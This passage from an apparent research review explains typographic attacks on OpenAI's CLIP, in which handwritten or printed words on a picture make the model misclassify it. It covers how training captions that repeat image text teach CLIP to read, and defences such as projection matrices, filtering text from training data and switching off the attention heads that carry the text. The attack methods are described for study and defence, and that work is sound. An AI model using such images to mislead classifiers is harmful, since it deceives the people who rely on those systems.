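This evidence doesn't establish that CLIP knows which item is the fruit and which is the writing, though. A sentence that mentions both an apple and an iPod might score highest just because it matches two things in the picture. The obvious control is the swapped sentence, "an iPod with a note saying apple". If that scored just as well, CLIP would have detected both items but not how they were related.

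In their larger test of wording, Lemesle and colleagues also tried sentences that only indicate which part of the image matters, and CLIP responded weakly to them. Three sentences that directed CLIP to the picture under the text, such as "a red word label over a picture of a dog", lowered the share of changed answers from 74% to between 63% and 70%. Three that directed CLIP to the text raised the share to between 78% and 88%.

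The wording that brought the figure down to 35% named the actual word, such as "electric", in every candidate. The reason it helped so much is probably arithmetical. The odds between two candidates depend only on the difference between their similarities to the picture:

pₐ / p_b = exp(100 · (cos(I, Tₐ) − cos(I, T_b)))

If mentioning "electric" adds about the same amount to both similarities, the addition cancels, and the object decides.

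Some of the changes behind the 35% figure may have little to do with reading, although the figure still seems high for a solved problem. In a separate test with the usual wording, Lemesle and colleagues wrote the random string "mzwxnmsczp" on the pictures, and 18% of answers changed. Those letters don't name anything, so covering part of the picture or making it look unusual must be enough to change some answers. A more serious limitation is that the method requires knowing what the attacker wrote.

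### Removing the spelling from the vector

If the image vector contains both the object and the word, it might be possible to take one out. Materzyńska and colleagues did this for a CLIP vision transformer whose image vectors have 512 entries. They left CLIP itself unchanged and trained a matrix W that turns each vector into a shorter one. The comparison between a picture and a sentence then becomes

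cos(W I, W T)

in place of cos(I, T). They trained one matrix to "forget to spell", which should keep the visual content, and another to "learn to spell", which should keep the writing.

Each training example had five parts. One example might contain a photograph of a dog, the typed sentence "an image of a dog", an image of the word "quiet" in black on a white background, the same word typed, and the dog photograph with "quiet" written across it. Training for the forgetting matrix rewards a close match between the photograph and the sentence naming its class, and between the photograph with and without the word. It penalises matches that depend on the writing, such as that between the labelled photograph and "quiet". Training for the spelling matrix rewards the matches that are penalised for the forgetting matrix, and penalises those that are rewarded.

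The photographs came from ImageNet, and the words came from a list of about 200,000 English words. The researchers held back a tenth of the words for testing. Half the examples used random letters instead of a real word, so the matrix had to work for spelling in general.

One more term in the loss proved essential:

γ ‖1 − W Wᵀ‖

Here 1 is the identity matrix and γ is a constant, set to 0.5. The term is zero when the rows of W have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. W can then only remove some directions from the vectors and leave the rest unchanged. Without this term, the forgetting matrix classified only 12.9% of ordinary photographs correctly.

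The spelling matrix worked best with 64 dimensions and the forgetting matrix with 256. These are the results on test data.

| Task | Full vector (512) | Forget to spell (256) | Learn to spell (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an ordinary photograph | 56.7% | 50.4% | 0.2% |
| Classify a photograph with text on it | 33.0% | 40.6% | 0.1% |
| Match a picture of a real word to the typed word | 76.3% | 1.4% | 91.9% |
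| Match a picture of random letters to the typed letters | 61.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% |

With an eighth of the vector's dimensions, CLIP matched written words better than with the full vector but could hardly recognise objects. With half of the dimensions, it lost nearly all ability to match written words but kept most of its ability to recognise objects.

Spelling and visual content seem to lie mostly in different directions of the vector to begin with, rather than being forced apart by training that explicitly penalised the unwanted ability. In the same paper, Materzyńska and colleagues tested two simpler versions without that penalty. When they rewarded only the match between pictures of words and typed words, accuracy on photographs still fell to 1%. The score on real words fell to 2.1% when they rewarded only the match between photographs and class names.

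The researchers also took 180 photographs of 20 objects with misleading labels. Unmodified CLIP identified the object in 49.4% of the photographs, and the forgetting matrix raised this to 77.2%, although its training had included only computer-generated text.

The benefit was smaller on ImageNet. The matrix raised accuracy by 7.6 points on photographs with text but lowered it by 6.3 points on ordinary ones, so it would help only someone who expects many attacks. Adding text still lowered accuracy by about 10 points with the matrix, compared with about 24 with the full vector. Some of the remaining loss may come from letters covering the object, which no projection could repair.

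As a further check, they used CLIP to steer an image generator, which repeatedly adjusts a picture until its CLIP vector is close to that of a given word. With ordinary CLIP, the picture often contains the word itself in crude letters. With the forgetting matrix, the letters mostly disappeared and the subject remained, while the spelling matrix filled the pictures with rough but legible writing. A text-detection program found the requested word 55 percentage points more often with the spelling matrix than with the forgetting one.

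This result counts against OpenAI's explanation but does not refute it. If CLIP represented a written word and its object as the same thing, removing the word would have removed the object too. But the two could be separable in CLIP's output and still share neurons earlier in the network. For example, the finance neuron could respond to both dollar signs and piggy banks, while other neurons indicate which of the two is in the picture. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* notes that the 2022 work showed the two kinds of processing to be separable but did not locate the units responsible.

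### Related and unrelated words

Lemesle and colleagues approached the question of sharing from psychology. People take longer to say what a picture shows when the wrong word is printed across it, and longer still when the word is close in meaning to the picture. "Cat" on a picture of a dog, for example, should slow them more than "table".

Most theories of this effect assume that words and pictures activate a common store of meanings. The picture activates "dog", the word activates "cat", and the person must select one of them, which is harder when the two are close in meaning. If written words had a separate store, there would be no obvious reason for a related word to interfere more than an unrelated one. Greater interference from related words is therefore evidence for a common store, and its absence in CLIP would be evidence against one.

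To test this, the researchers wrote each of 150 words on each of 274 pictures, making 41,100 combinations. Twelve of the words were broad categories such as "animal", and the other 138 were ordinary names such as "dog". CLIP then chose either from the 12 broad categories or from the 138 names. The table shows how often the written word changed CLIP's answer.

| Word on the picture | Choosing a broad category | Choosing an ordinary name |
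|---|---|---|
| Broad category | 93% | 41% |
| Ordinary name | 28% | 74% |

The word had the most effect when it was one of the possible answers, but it had some effect even when it was not. When an ordinary name changed CLIP's choice of broad category, the new category fitted the word in 36% of cases, as when "dog" produced "animal", compared with about 8% expected from guessing among the 12 categories. CLIP must therefore have used some of the word's meaning, though the link between "dog" and "animal" could lie in the text encoder.

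Next, the researchers measured how close in meaning each added word was to CLIP's original answer for the picture, using word2vec, a language model that places words with similar uses close together. If CLIP behaved like people, the words that changed its answer should have been closer to the original answer than the words that didn't. They found no such difference in any of the four conditions or for any of the six CLIP image encoders they tried. Similarity in spelling made no difference either.

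Lemesle and colleagues took both this result and their comparison of whole image vectors as evidence against a shared code in CLIP's image encoder. The result shows a mismatch with human behaviour, but it's weaker evidence about what happens inside CLIP, for two reasons.

A shared code doesn't clearly predict more errors from related words. Suppose that the written word "cat" and a photograph of a dog both activate a neuron for pets. That neuron raises the scores for both "cat" and "dog", so the word partly supports the correct answer. At the same time, "cat" probably had a higher score than "table" before anyone wrote on the picture, so it has a smaller gap to close. These effects work in opposite directions and might cancel. The human finding is also about delays, which are a different measure from errors.

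The other objection is that the text may have affected answers too strongly for the test to show whether its meaning mattered. When 93% of answers change, almost any word works, so meaning can make little difference. This objection doesn't apply to the conditions in which only 28% or 41% of answers changed, and the researchers found no effect of meaning there either.

A small control experiment shows that it matters whether the text is a real word. "Animal" changed 58% of answers, while "atipol" and "alipil", invented words modelled on it, changed 27% and 28%. The invented words look much like "animal", so the general appearance of the writing can't explain the gap. But "animal" may have changed more answers because CLIP recognises its spelling, rather than because the word and pictures of animals affect CLIP similarly.

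Separating spelling from meaning requires pairs of words that differ in only one of the two. Wang and Ma (2025) later built such a set in *Textural or Textual*, using synonyms that look different and similar-looking words with different meanings. They found that spelling and meaning compete in the models' early layers.

### Classifiers that cannot read

Goh and colleagues claimed that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons, and OpenAI believed that the problem had "not manifested in previous systems", but neither publication reported an attack on an older system. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested typographic attacks on both CLIP models and standard classifiers of similar design trained on ImageNet's labels. For every picture in ImageNet's validation set, they chose a wrong class at random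 and wrote its name on the picture at eight positions.

| Model | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Answers matching the written class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 68.7% | 0.03% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9% | 22.6% | 40.4% |
| ViT-B/32, standard | 78.7% | 75.0% | 0.02% |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 63.4% | 45.1% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16, standard | 84.2% | 80.1% | 0.02% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 66.9% | 45.6% | 25.1% |
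| RN50x4, CLIP | 66.3% | 27.1% | 44.2% |

The text did lower the accuracy of the standard classifiers, but apparently only by cluttering the pictures. The standard ResNet-50 was wrong on 31.3% of the pictures with text, but the written word did not make it detectably more likely to choose the class the word named. If its wrong answers had been spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, they would have matched the written one in 0.03% of all pictures (31.3% / 999), which is the rate Wang and colleagues measured.

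The contrast is even clearer on CIFAR-10 with the text at four positions. The text reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy to 13.9%, but the model chose the written class only 8.2% of the time, slightly less than if its errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The CLIP ResNet-50 chose the written class 99.4% of the time. Fort's experiment with wrong stickers lacked a count of how often CLIP chose the written class. This test provides one, although it used printed text repeated four times.

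On RN50x4, the model in which OpenAI studied the neurons, attacks with random class names succeeded 44.2% of the time. This is a better guide to the model's general vulnerability than the 97% that OpenAI reported for its best attacks. The text reduced the number of correct answers by well over half, so it must often have led the model to a wrong answer other than the one written on the image.

The two CLIP vision transformers were less susceptible than the ResNets. ViT-B/32, which cuts pictures into larger patches than ViT-B/16, was the least susceptible. Larger patches may make small letters harder to read, though the paper doesn't test this.

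Wang and colleagues also used a program to search for better class descriptions. These slightly raised accuracy on ordinary pictures but did not protect the CLIP ResNets, and RN50x4 predicted the written class even more often, 48.3% of the time. Improving the wording in general evidently does not defend against the attack. The descriptions that helped in the earlier experiments mentioned the writing.

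The comparison supports OpenAI's belief about previous systems, at least for standard ImageNet classifiers. Wang and colleagues attribute CLIP's vulnerability to its multimodal neurons, but they did not examine any neurons, and CLIP differs from the standard classifiers in many other ways. It learned from captions and from far more images, and it classifies images by comparing them with sentences. The most important difference is that CLIP can read and the standard classifiers apparently can't, so a word like "guillotine" would not mislead them, whatever kinds of neuron they have.

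The results therefore support a weaker claim than Goh and colleagues made, namely that the attack requires a model that has learned to connect writing with classes. A model can learn this without captions, since written names also misled the small ResNet from 2022, which had learned only from class labels.

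## How the training captions taught CLIP to read

OpenAI did not set out to teach CLIP to read. Researchers have offered two explanations for how it learned to do so from matching pictures with captions. According to Goh and colleagues, captions are full of abstract subjects, so the image encoder had to learn those subjects too. A later, simpler explanation is that many captions repeat words visible in the picture, so spotting those words is an easy way to find the right caption.

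### Inverse grounding

Goh and colleagues reasoned that CLIP's text encoder should learn features for topics, such as a country or a holiday, from captions, as language models generally do. But the training loss compares only the final vectors of the two encoders, so representing a topic helps match images to captions only if both encoders do it. Either the text encoder must lose its topic features or the image encoder must learn visual counterparts. Goh and colleagues believed that the image encoder had learned them.

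They called this "inverse grounding". Grounding a language model means training it on something besides text, such as pictures, in the hope of connecting its words to the world. In CLIP, language would instead influence vision. The caption of a stadium photograph may name the sport and even a player, so an encoder that detected only grass and people could not match the photograph to its caption. On this account, words in an image are another clue to its topic. A sign saying "Paris" and a photograph of the Eiffel Tower both suggest a caption about France, and one neuron may come to respond to both.

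Goh and colleagues also looked at a version of CLIP from earlier experiments, which OpenAI had trained to generate captions word by word instead of matching captions to images. They said its features seemed "pretty similar" but gave no measurements. If they were right, multimodal neurons don't depend on the contrastive loss. The similarity is plausible because the two kinds of training produce encoders of similar quality. In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) matched the data, computing power and model size, and found that encoders trained to generate captions were competitive with contrastive ones at classification and better at tasks that combine vision and language.

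However, the caption-generating version can't show which of the two accounts is right, because a model that writes captions also does better if it can copy words from the picture.

### Captions that repeat the picture

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, counted how often this happens in LAION-2B, a public dataset of almost two billion image-caption pairs that developers have used to train open versions of CLIP. Using a text-recognition program, they found text in 54.6% of the images. In 664 million of them, a third of the dataset, at least one of the words also appeared in the caption. (The paper's introduction puts the share of such captions at over 90%, but its own counts contradict this.) About 15% of all caption words appeared in the picture, or 30% after allowing for misread letters.

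Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *T-MARS* when they sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand, according to what the image and caption had in common. In 20.7% of the pairs, the text was the only thing in the image that matched the caption, as on many book covers. In another 19.1%, both the text and the rest of the image matched the caption.

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, and captions in LAION probably repeat text from their images more often than captions on the web in general. LAION's makers kept only image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had given a similarity of at least about 0.28, and CLIP gives higher scores when the caption repeats words in the image. When Lin and colleagues painted over the repeated words in LAION images, the mean similarity to the caption fell from 0.336 to 0.299. Painting over randomly placed areas instead left it at 0.334. In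 Conceptual 12M, a dataset built without CLIP, 37% of the images contained text, but only about 6% of caption words appeared in the image, compared with 15% in LAION. Captions evidently repeat text from images even in data that was not filtered with CLIP, though less often.

### A batch of four pairs

A small invented batch shows why repetition rewards reading. It has one photograph and three plain book covers that differ only in their titles.

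| Picture | Caption |
|---|---|
| A dog on a beach | "dog running on a beach" |
| A cover with the title "Emma" | "Emma, paperback" |
| A cover with the title "Dracula" | "Dracula, paperback" |
| A cover with the title "Walden" | "Walden, paperback" |

Suppose that the image encoder can tell dogs from books but can't read. The dog photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.10 to the others. Each cover has a similarity of 0.30 to all three book captions and 0.10 to the dog caption. With the usual scaling factor of 100, the loss for each picture (the negative logarithm of the right caption's probability) is

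dog: −ln[ e³⁰ / (e³⁰ + 3e¹⁰) ] ≈ 0

each cover: −ln[ e³⁰ / (3e³⁰ + e¹⁰) ] ≈ ln 3 ≈ 1.10

The average over the four pictures is 0.82. Getting better at recognising books can't lower this average, because all three covers are equally good examples of a book.

Now suppose that the encoder learns to read the titles, which raises each cover's similarity to its own caption to 0.35:

each cover: −ln[ e³⁵ / (e³⁵ + 2e³⁰ + e¹⁰) ] ≈ 0.013

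Reading lowers the average to 0.010. The other half of the loss, which is computed by matching each caption to its picture, falls by the same amount in this example, so almost all of the loss is gone.

The gain can be larger in OpenAI's batches of 32,768 pairs. If a model could only tell that a cover was one of 300 similar ones, its loss on that cover would be ln 300, or about 5.7.

There is evidence of this effect in real training. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Less is More* that CLIP models trained on ordinary web data had a lower loss on ordinary batches than on batches of images without text. Pairs with text in the image were apparently easier to match.

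But the loss can reward more than spelling. If the three book captions are changed to "Jane Austen novel", "vampire story" and "life beside a pond", matching letters no longer helps, and the average loss goes back up to 0.82. To lower it, the encoder must connect each printed title with the book's subject, as inverse grounding suggests. The two accounts are therefore compatible, but how much each contributes is an open question.

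### Adding and removing repetition

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tested captions that repeated meaningless text from the picture. They gave each picture its own number, wrote it across the top in handwritten digits and added it to the end of the caption. The numbers were unrelated to the pictures' content, so there was no topic to learn from them.

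A small model trained from scratch on these pairs matched new pictures and captions perfectly when they had numbers but scored zero when they didn't, so it had learned nothing useful except how to read digits. OpenAI's CLIP, after further training on the same pairs, also scored perfectly with numbers, but without them it did worse than before that training. Putting numbers in only the pictures or only the captions had little or no effect. These results are strong evidence that repetition alone can teach a model to read, although the numbers were an unusually good clue because each one identified its pair.

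Lin and colleagues studied natural repetition by training small CLIP models on different sets of three million LAION pairs. They trained BLIP, a related model that can also answer questions, on the same sets. The table shows the CLIP ResNets' zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and BLIP's accuracy on TextVQA, a test with questions about text in pictures.

| Training pairs | CLIP on ImageNet | BLIP on TextVQA |
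|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| No text in the images | 22.8% | 13.7% |
| Text in every image | 7.1% | 19.1% |
| Text in every image, none repeated in the caption | 19.3% | 14.0% |
| At least 30% of caption words in the image | 3.1% | 19.3% |
| All caption words in the image | 1.2% | 18.5% |

The most informative models were trained on images whose text shared no words with their captions. A cover that says "Emma" with the caption "Jane Austen novel" would belong in this set. After this training, BLIP did hardly better on TextVQA than after training on images without any text, which suggests that associations in meaning are not enough to teach reading from scratch.

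The differences on TextVQA are small, perhaps because BLIP received further training on the questions themselves. They are larger on a test of finding the right caption for a picture when the captions mention text in the picture. BLIP found the right caption 81.4% of the time after training on images with text, 54.6% when the training captions contained none of that text, and 48.7% when the training images had no text. With three million training pairs, then, most of the reading ability comes from captions repeating the text in their images. The meaning of the text might contribute more with hundreds of millions of pairs.

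### Taking the text out

If CLIP learns to read from text in its training images, removing those images should protect it from typographic attacks. Cao and colleagues at Apple tested this on 1.1 billion image-caption pairs, about 40% of which had text in the image. They trained each model for the same number of steps. They then attacked the models by writing the name of an easily confused class at a random position on each ImageNet picture.

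| Training data | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Random 0.7 billion pairs | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| All pairs, with text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| 0.7 billion pairs without text in the image | 70.8% | 68.8% |

The misleading text lowered the accuracy of the model trained without text by only two percentage points, and some of that drop may come from letters covering the object. The random sample of the same size shows that the smaller dataset isn't the reason the drop was so small. So CLIP's design and loss function don't make it vulnerable by themselves. But the result fits both accounts, because a model that never sees dollar signs can't learn what they mean either.

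Blurring protected the model much less, even though the blur was meant to make the text unreadable to people. This may be because a blurred book cover still had a caption with the title in it, so training would still have rewarded the model for using any trace of the letters. Removing the pair would have eliminated that reward.

Removing every image with text also discards useful pictures, such as a wine bottle labelled "vintage" with the caption "vintage wine". To keep these, Maini and colleagues masked the text in each image, used an existing CLIP model to compare the masked image with the caption, and dropped the half of the pairs that matched worst. They then trained a new model on the remaining images with their text restored. On a pool of 64 million LAION pairs, this raised a CLIP ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 32.5%. Dropping images whose text matched the caption raised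 it only to 29.1%. The method was designed to improve recognition and probably protects less against attacks, since the model still trains on captions that repeat text in the images.

Filtering training pairs by CLIP's similarity score seems to make models more vulnerable to typographic attacks. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photographs of hundreds of kinds of object next to handwritten notes, and had models choose between the object and the word. A vision transformer trained on unfiltered web data chose the object in 88.7% of the pictures, while one of the same design trained on data filtered by CLIP score did so in 71.2%. The difference would make sense if the filter favours captions that repeat text in the image, but the filtered data may also have produced a more capable model that reads better for that reason.

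### Reading without captions

Two studies from 2025 compared CLIP with models that learn from images alone. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and an image-only model called DINO on the same ten million images. With a linear probe, the two classified ImageNet images about equally well. They then connected each image encoder to a language model and trained the combination to answer questions. On questions that required reading, the model with CLIP was right 47.5% of the time and the model with DINO 40.0%, so captions had helped.

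Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, found that the choice of training images can make up for missing captions. In their test on text and charts, CLIP scored 36.1% and an image-only model trained on the same two billion images scored 26.8%. The image-only model's score rose to 33.2% when they trained it only on images that contained text, and to 40.4% when they used only charts, tables and documents, which were 1.3% of the original images.

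An image encoder can therefore learn to represent letters without captions. But the language model in these tests learned what the letters meant from its own training. A typographic attack on zero-shot CLIP also requires a link between the letters in the picture and a typed class name, and image-only training includes no typed words.

### From spelling to meaning

Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, followed CLIP models through training to see when they learned to read. For each of 3,000 captions, they made one picture of the scene and another of the caption's words. The models got steadily better at recognizing objects from the start, but they could hardly match the picture of the words to the typed caption until they had seen about 200 million training examples. The ability then appeared abruptly, and the models eventually chose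 the right caption more than 70% of the time.

Matching the picture of the words to the picture of the scene came later and remained much harder. The models reached about 10%, and a larger one about 20%. Park and colleagues suggested that the models might rely on superficial patterns, such as a single word, instead of understanding the caption.

The order fits the repeated-caption account, in which a model first learns to match a printed word to the same word in type. But 10% is about 300 times better than guessing among 3,000 pictures, so the models had learned something about what the words describe. The comparison is also harder than it looks, because CLIP's training never compares two pictures directly.

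Captions that repeat the text in an image can explain the iPod and pizza attacks, in which the added word is the name of the class. They don't explain as easily why a neuron responds to both dollar signs and piggy banks. Such captions teach a model to match a picture of "$$$" to a typed "$$$", but something else has to connect "$$$" to piggy banks.

The text encoder could link dollar signs to piggy banks, since captions about dollars, savings and piggy banks probably use many of the same words. But the dollar-sign attack also worked on the linear probe, so the image encoder must have learned some of the connection too. This could happen through inverse grounding. If the text encoder gives similar vectors to captions about dollars and captions about piggy banks, training pulls the vectors for the matching pictures closer together.

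A more ordinary explanation is that the image encoder may have learned the connection from photographs captioned "piggy bank", since some piggy banks have dollar signs painted on them. One could test this by removing all pictures that show both dollar signs and piggy banks from a public dataset such as LAION and training a new CLIP model on the rest. If dollar signs still made its linear probe classify images as "piggy bank", the model would probably have learned the connection from the language of the captions.

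## Attention heads and sparse features, 2023 to 2026

Most later researchers studied vision transformers, which are easier to analyze part by part than ResNets. Each layer has attention heads and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running total, so the final class token is a sum of contributions from all the heads and MLP blocks. Bu and Gandelsman point out that a CLIP ResNet replaces negative values with zero after each addition, so only its last layer can be split up exactly in this way.

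### Describing heads in words

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this sum to find out which parts of the network write the image vector. Apart from some normalisation steps, the vector is

I = c₀ + Σₗ Σₕ Σᵢ cᵢₗₕ + Σₗ mₗ

Here cᵢₗₕ is the contribution of head h in layer l to the class token from position i, mₗ is the contribution of the MLP block in layer l, and c₀ is the starting value. To test a component, they replaced its contribution with its average over ImageNet, which removes any information about the particular image. Replacing the contributions of all the MLP blocks at once lowered zero-shot accuracy by only about 1 to 3 points, and replacing those of all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference.

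This test counts only what each part adds directly to the class token, so neurons can still matter indirectly. A neuron may change an image patch that a later head then reads. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, measured these indirect effects in one of OpenAI's transformers. Neurons in fairly late layers had significant effects, each on fewer than 2% of images, and each pushed the image vector in roughly one direction. In this respect they are fairly similar to the specialised neurons of the 2021 account.

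Each head's contribution lies in the same space as CLIP's sentence vectors, so a head can be described by the sentences that match its output. Gandelsman and colleagues started with a pool of 3,498 sentences. For each head, their procedure picks the sentence whose direction captures the most variation in the head's output across images, removes that direction, and repeats. Sixty sentences per head kept ImageNet accuracy at 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model.

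The first sentence for one late head was "A photo with the letter V", and the next four named the letters F, D, T and X. The researchers labelled this head "Letters". They found others for colours, shapes and places, though many heads had no clear role. A head they labelled "Counting" matched both "Image with six subjects" and "An image of the number 3". It may handle pictured quantities and written numerals together, much as a multimodal neuron responds to a thing and its name. But both sentences might match only because the text encoder places them close together, whatever the head does with images.

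They also used the labels to remove a misleading non-text cue, the background. CLIP tends to misclassify water birds photographed on land and land birds photographed on water. Averaging out the heads for places and backgrounds raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 47.7% to 72.9%. Averaging out ten randomly chosen heads instead gave 57.7% in the best of five trials.

### Multimodal neurons in a text-only model

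In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, also has neurons that connect pictures with words. Earlier researchers had enabled GPT-J to caption images by joining it to BEIT, an image encoder trained without text, through a single linear layer that they trained on captioned images.

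The translation from image to words apparently happens inside GPT-J rather than in the linear layer, because the words closest to the layer's output for each image patch matched the picture no better than words chosen from random vectors. To find the neurons involved, the researchers multiplied each neuron's activation by how much a small change in that activation would affect the score of a word in the caption. One high-scoring neuron responded to horses in the picture and made words such as "horses" and "ponies" more probable.

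Schwettmann and colleagues then ran a kind of ablation missing from the 2021 work. Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons lowered the probability of the caption's word by 80% on average, while switching off 6,400 random neurons in the same layers hardly changed it. Those 6,400 are only about 1.4% of GPT-J's roughly 459,000 such neurons, but far more than a single neuron for horses. They also differ in function from the neurons in CLIP, because they connect a picture to a word that the model writes, whereas a typographic attack depends on a word inside the picture.

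### Where text reaches the class token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) carried out the first detailed search inside CLIP's transformers for the cause of typographic attacks. They took pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each picture. At every layer of five openly available CLIP models, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to identify the object and the other to identify the written word.

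The object probe improved gradually across the layers. The text probe did badly through the first half of each model, improved steeply in the second half and exceeded 99% in the last layer. The final class token therefore contains almost complete information about which of the 100 names is in the picture, and much about the object.

Attention layers consistently raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLP blocks, which contain the transformer's neurons, tended to lower it. This suggests that the attention heads carry the written word from the image patches to the class token. The drop after an MLP block is harder to interpret because a linear probe detects information only in a simple form. The neurons may have discarded the word or recoded it as something else, such as its meaning.

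To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention falls on text:

T = average over images of (attention to patches with text / attention to all patches)

Attention here means attention from the class token. The researchers computed the score on 10,000 photographs that contained little text, after adding text at the bottom of each. Most heads had no preference for the area with the added text. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the model. The text probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after the first of these heads.

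In the smallest model's highest-scoring head, the class token paid more attention to the image patches when a picture contained text. When the class token attends to itself instead, the head gives it no new information. Ordinary photographs fell into two groups, and the group with more attention to the patches contained incidental text such as watermarks. As a detector of added text, the amount of attention to the patches had an area under the ROC curve of 0.887, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

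### Switching off the reading heads

A head that attends to text might still have nothing to do with the errors. Hufe and colleagues therefore switched heads off and checked how CLIP's answers changed:

1. Rank all the heads by their text score.
2. Take the next head on the list and set what it adds to the class token to zero. Leave what it adds to the patches alone.
3. Keep the head off if this improves accuracy on pictures with misleading text. Otherwise switch it back on.
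4. Stop when accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall a full point below the original model's, or when too many heads in a row have brought no improvement.

The table shows accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes. For comparison, it includes a defence that uses separate software to find the text, then blurs it before CLIP processes the image.

| Model | Heads switched off | Misleading text, original model | Misleading text, heads off | Misleading text, blurred | Change on ordinary pictures |
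|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | +0.6 points |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | −0.2 points |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | −0.3 points |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | −0.7 points |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | −0.3 points |

No model had more than 10.1% of its heads switched off, and accuracy rose by as much as 22.06 points, in ViT-G. Blurring the word raised accuracy more in every model. It removes the word but can't restore the part of the object behind the letters, so its gain is roughly the most any defence could achieve. In four of the models, switching off the heads achieved between 82% and 92% of that gain. In ViT-G it achieved only 67%, so a good deal of the text's influence on the answer must come by some other route.

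The same operation made CLIP worse at reading. On a test of matching a photograph of a word to the correct word in a short list, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-bigG's from 74.8% to 54.5%. This is good evidence that the heads carry information about text, though the models could still read to some extent without them.

Results on real sticky notes varied more. On the 2022 photographs of labelled objects, accuracy rose from 53.9% to 85.0% for ViT-B, but only from 50.6% to 60.6% for ViT-L. Defense-Prefix, a rival defence that puts a trained piece of text before every class name and leaves the image encoder unchanged, raised ViT-L to 82.8% on the same photographs. So for most of them, ViT-L's image vector still contained enough information to identify the object, but the ordinary class descriptions failed to extract it.

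The researchers also tested a version of CLIP adapted to diagnose skin lesions. Misleading text lowered its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off attention heads raised it to 81.4%.

### Turning the effect up and down

Because the procedure keeps a head off only when this helps against misleading text, some improvement on the pictures used for the selection was guaranteed. A second experiment gives better evidence about what the heads do. Hufe and colleagues left the chosen heads on and changed how they divide their attention:

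attention to the class token itself = α

attention to patch i = (1 − α) · aᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼ

where aᵢ is the original attention to patch i and the sum runs over all the patches. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to the class token, 45% to patches with text and 15% to other patches. Setting α to 0 changes this to 0%, 75% and 25%. Setting it to 0.8 changes it to 80%, 15% and 5%. The balance between text and the rest of the picture stays the same, and only the total amount that comes in from the patches changes.

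Raising α lowered the probability of the written class and raised that of the object, while lowering α made the attack more effective. It's hard to see why turning a head up would make CLIP favour the written word unless the head was passing that word on. The improvement at higher α would be weaker evidence on its own, because many kinds of damage might happen to improve accuracy on odd pictures.

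The result applies only to the class token. Text remains in the patches, and systems such as LLaVA, which connect CLIP to a language model to answer questions, also use the patches.

### Finding the heads with random directions

A head can attend to text and pass on something else about it, such as the colour of the letters. A group at the University of Virginia therefore looked at what the heads carry as well as where their attention goes. In the first of two papers, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, chose a direction u in the space of a head's output and computed, for each patch j,

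Aⱼ (⟨vⱼ, u⟩ − ⟨o, u⟩)

Aⱼ is the attention to the patch, vⱼ is the vector the head would take from it, and o is the head's total output. The angle brackets measure how far a vector extends along u. A positive value means more attention to this patch would push the head's output further along u. A head's score is high when the positive values fall mainly on patches with text.

The researchers drew the directions at random. They argue that this works like a lottery, since among many random directions a few should lie close to a meaningful one. If each direction has a probability p of being good enough, finding at least one with probability P takes

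K ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − p)

draws. With p at 1 in 200, for example, 919 draws give a 99% chance.

But the score averages over all the directions, so it doesn't depend on a few of them happening to be useful. It could work for a simpler reason. The positive part of the expression above, averaged over random directions, is proportional to Aⱼ |vⱼ − o|, the attention to a patch multiplied by how much the patch's content differs from the head's overall output. The method is therefore close to the attention score in *Dyslexify*, with extra weight for patches whose content is distinctive.

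Suppressing very few attention heads works well. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 pictures with misleading text, ViT-H named the object in 53.4% of them. Suppressing four heads raised this to 66.5%, and suppressing 15 raised it to 76.3%. The largest gain Liu and colleagues report on any dataset is 36.1 points.

### Sparse features

Another line of work replaced neurons with learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's activations x as a combination of a large number of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one image:

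z = σ(Wx + b), x ≈ Dz

Here z lists each feature's strength, σ sets most of these strengths to zero, and each column of D is a feature's direction. W, b and D come from training. A feature can be any direction in the activations, so a concept without its own neuron, such as San Francisco in the 2021 study, could still have a feature.

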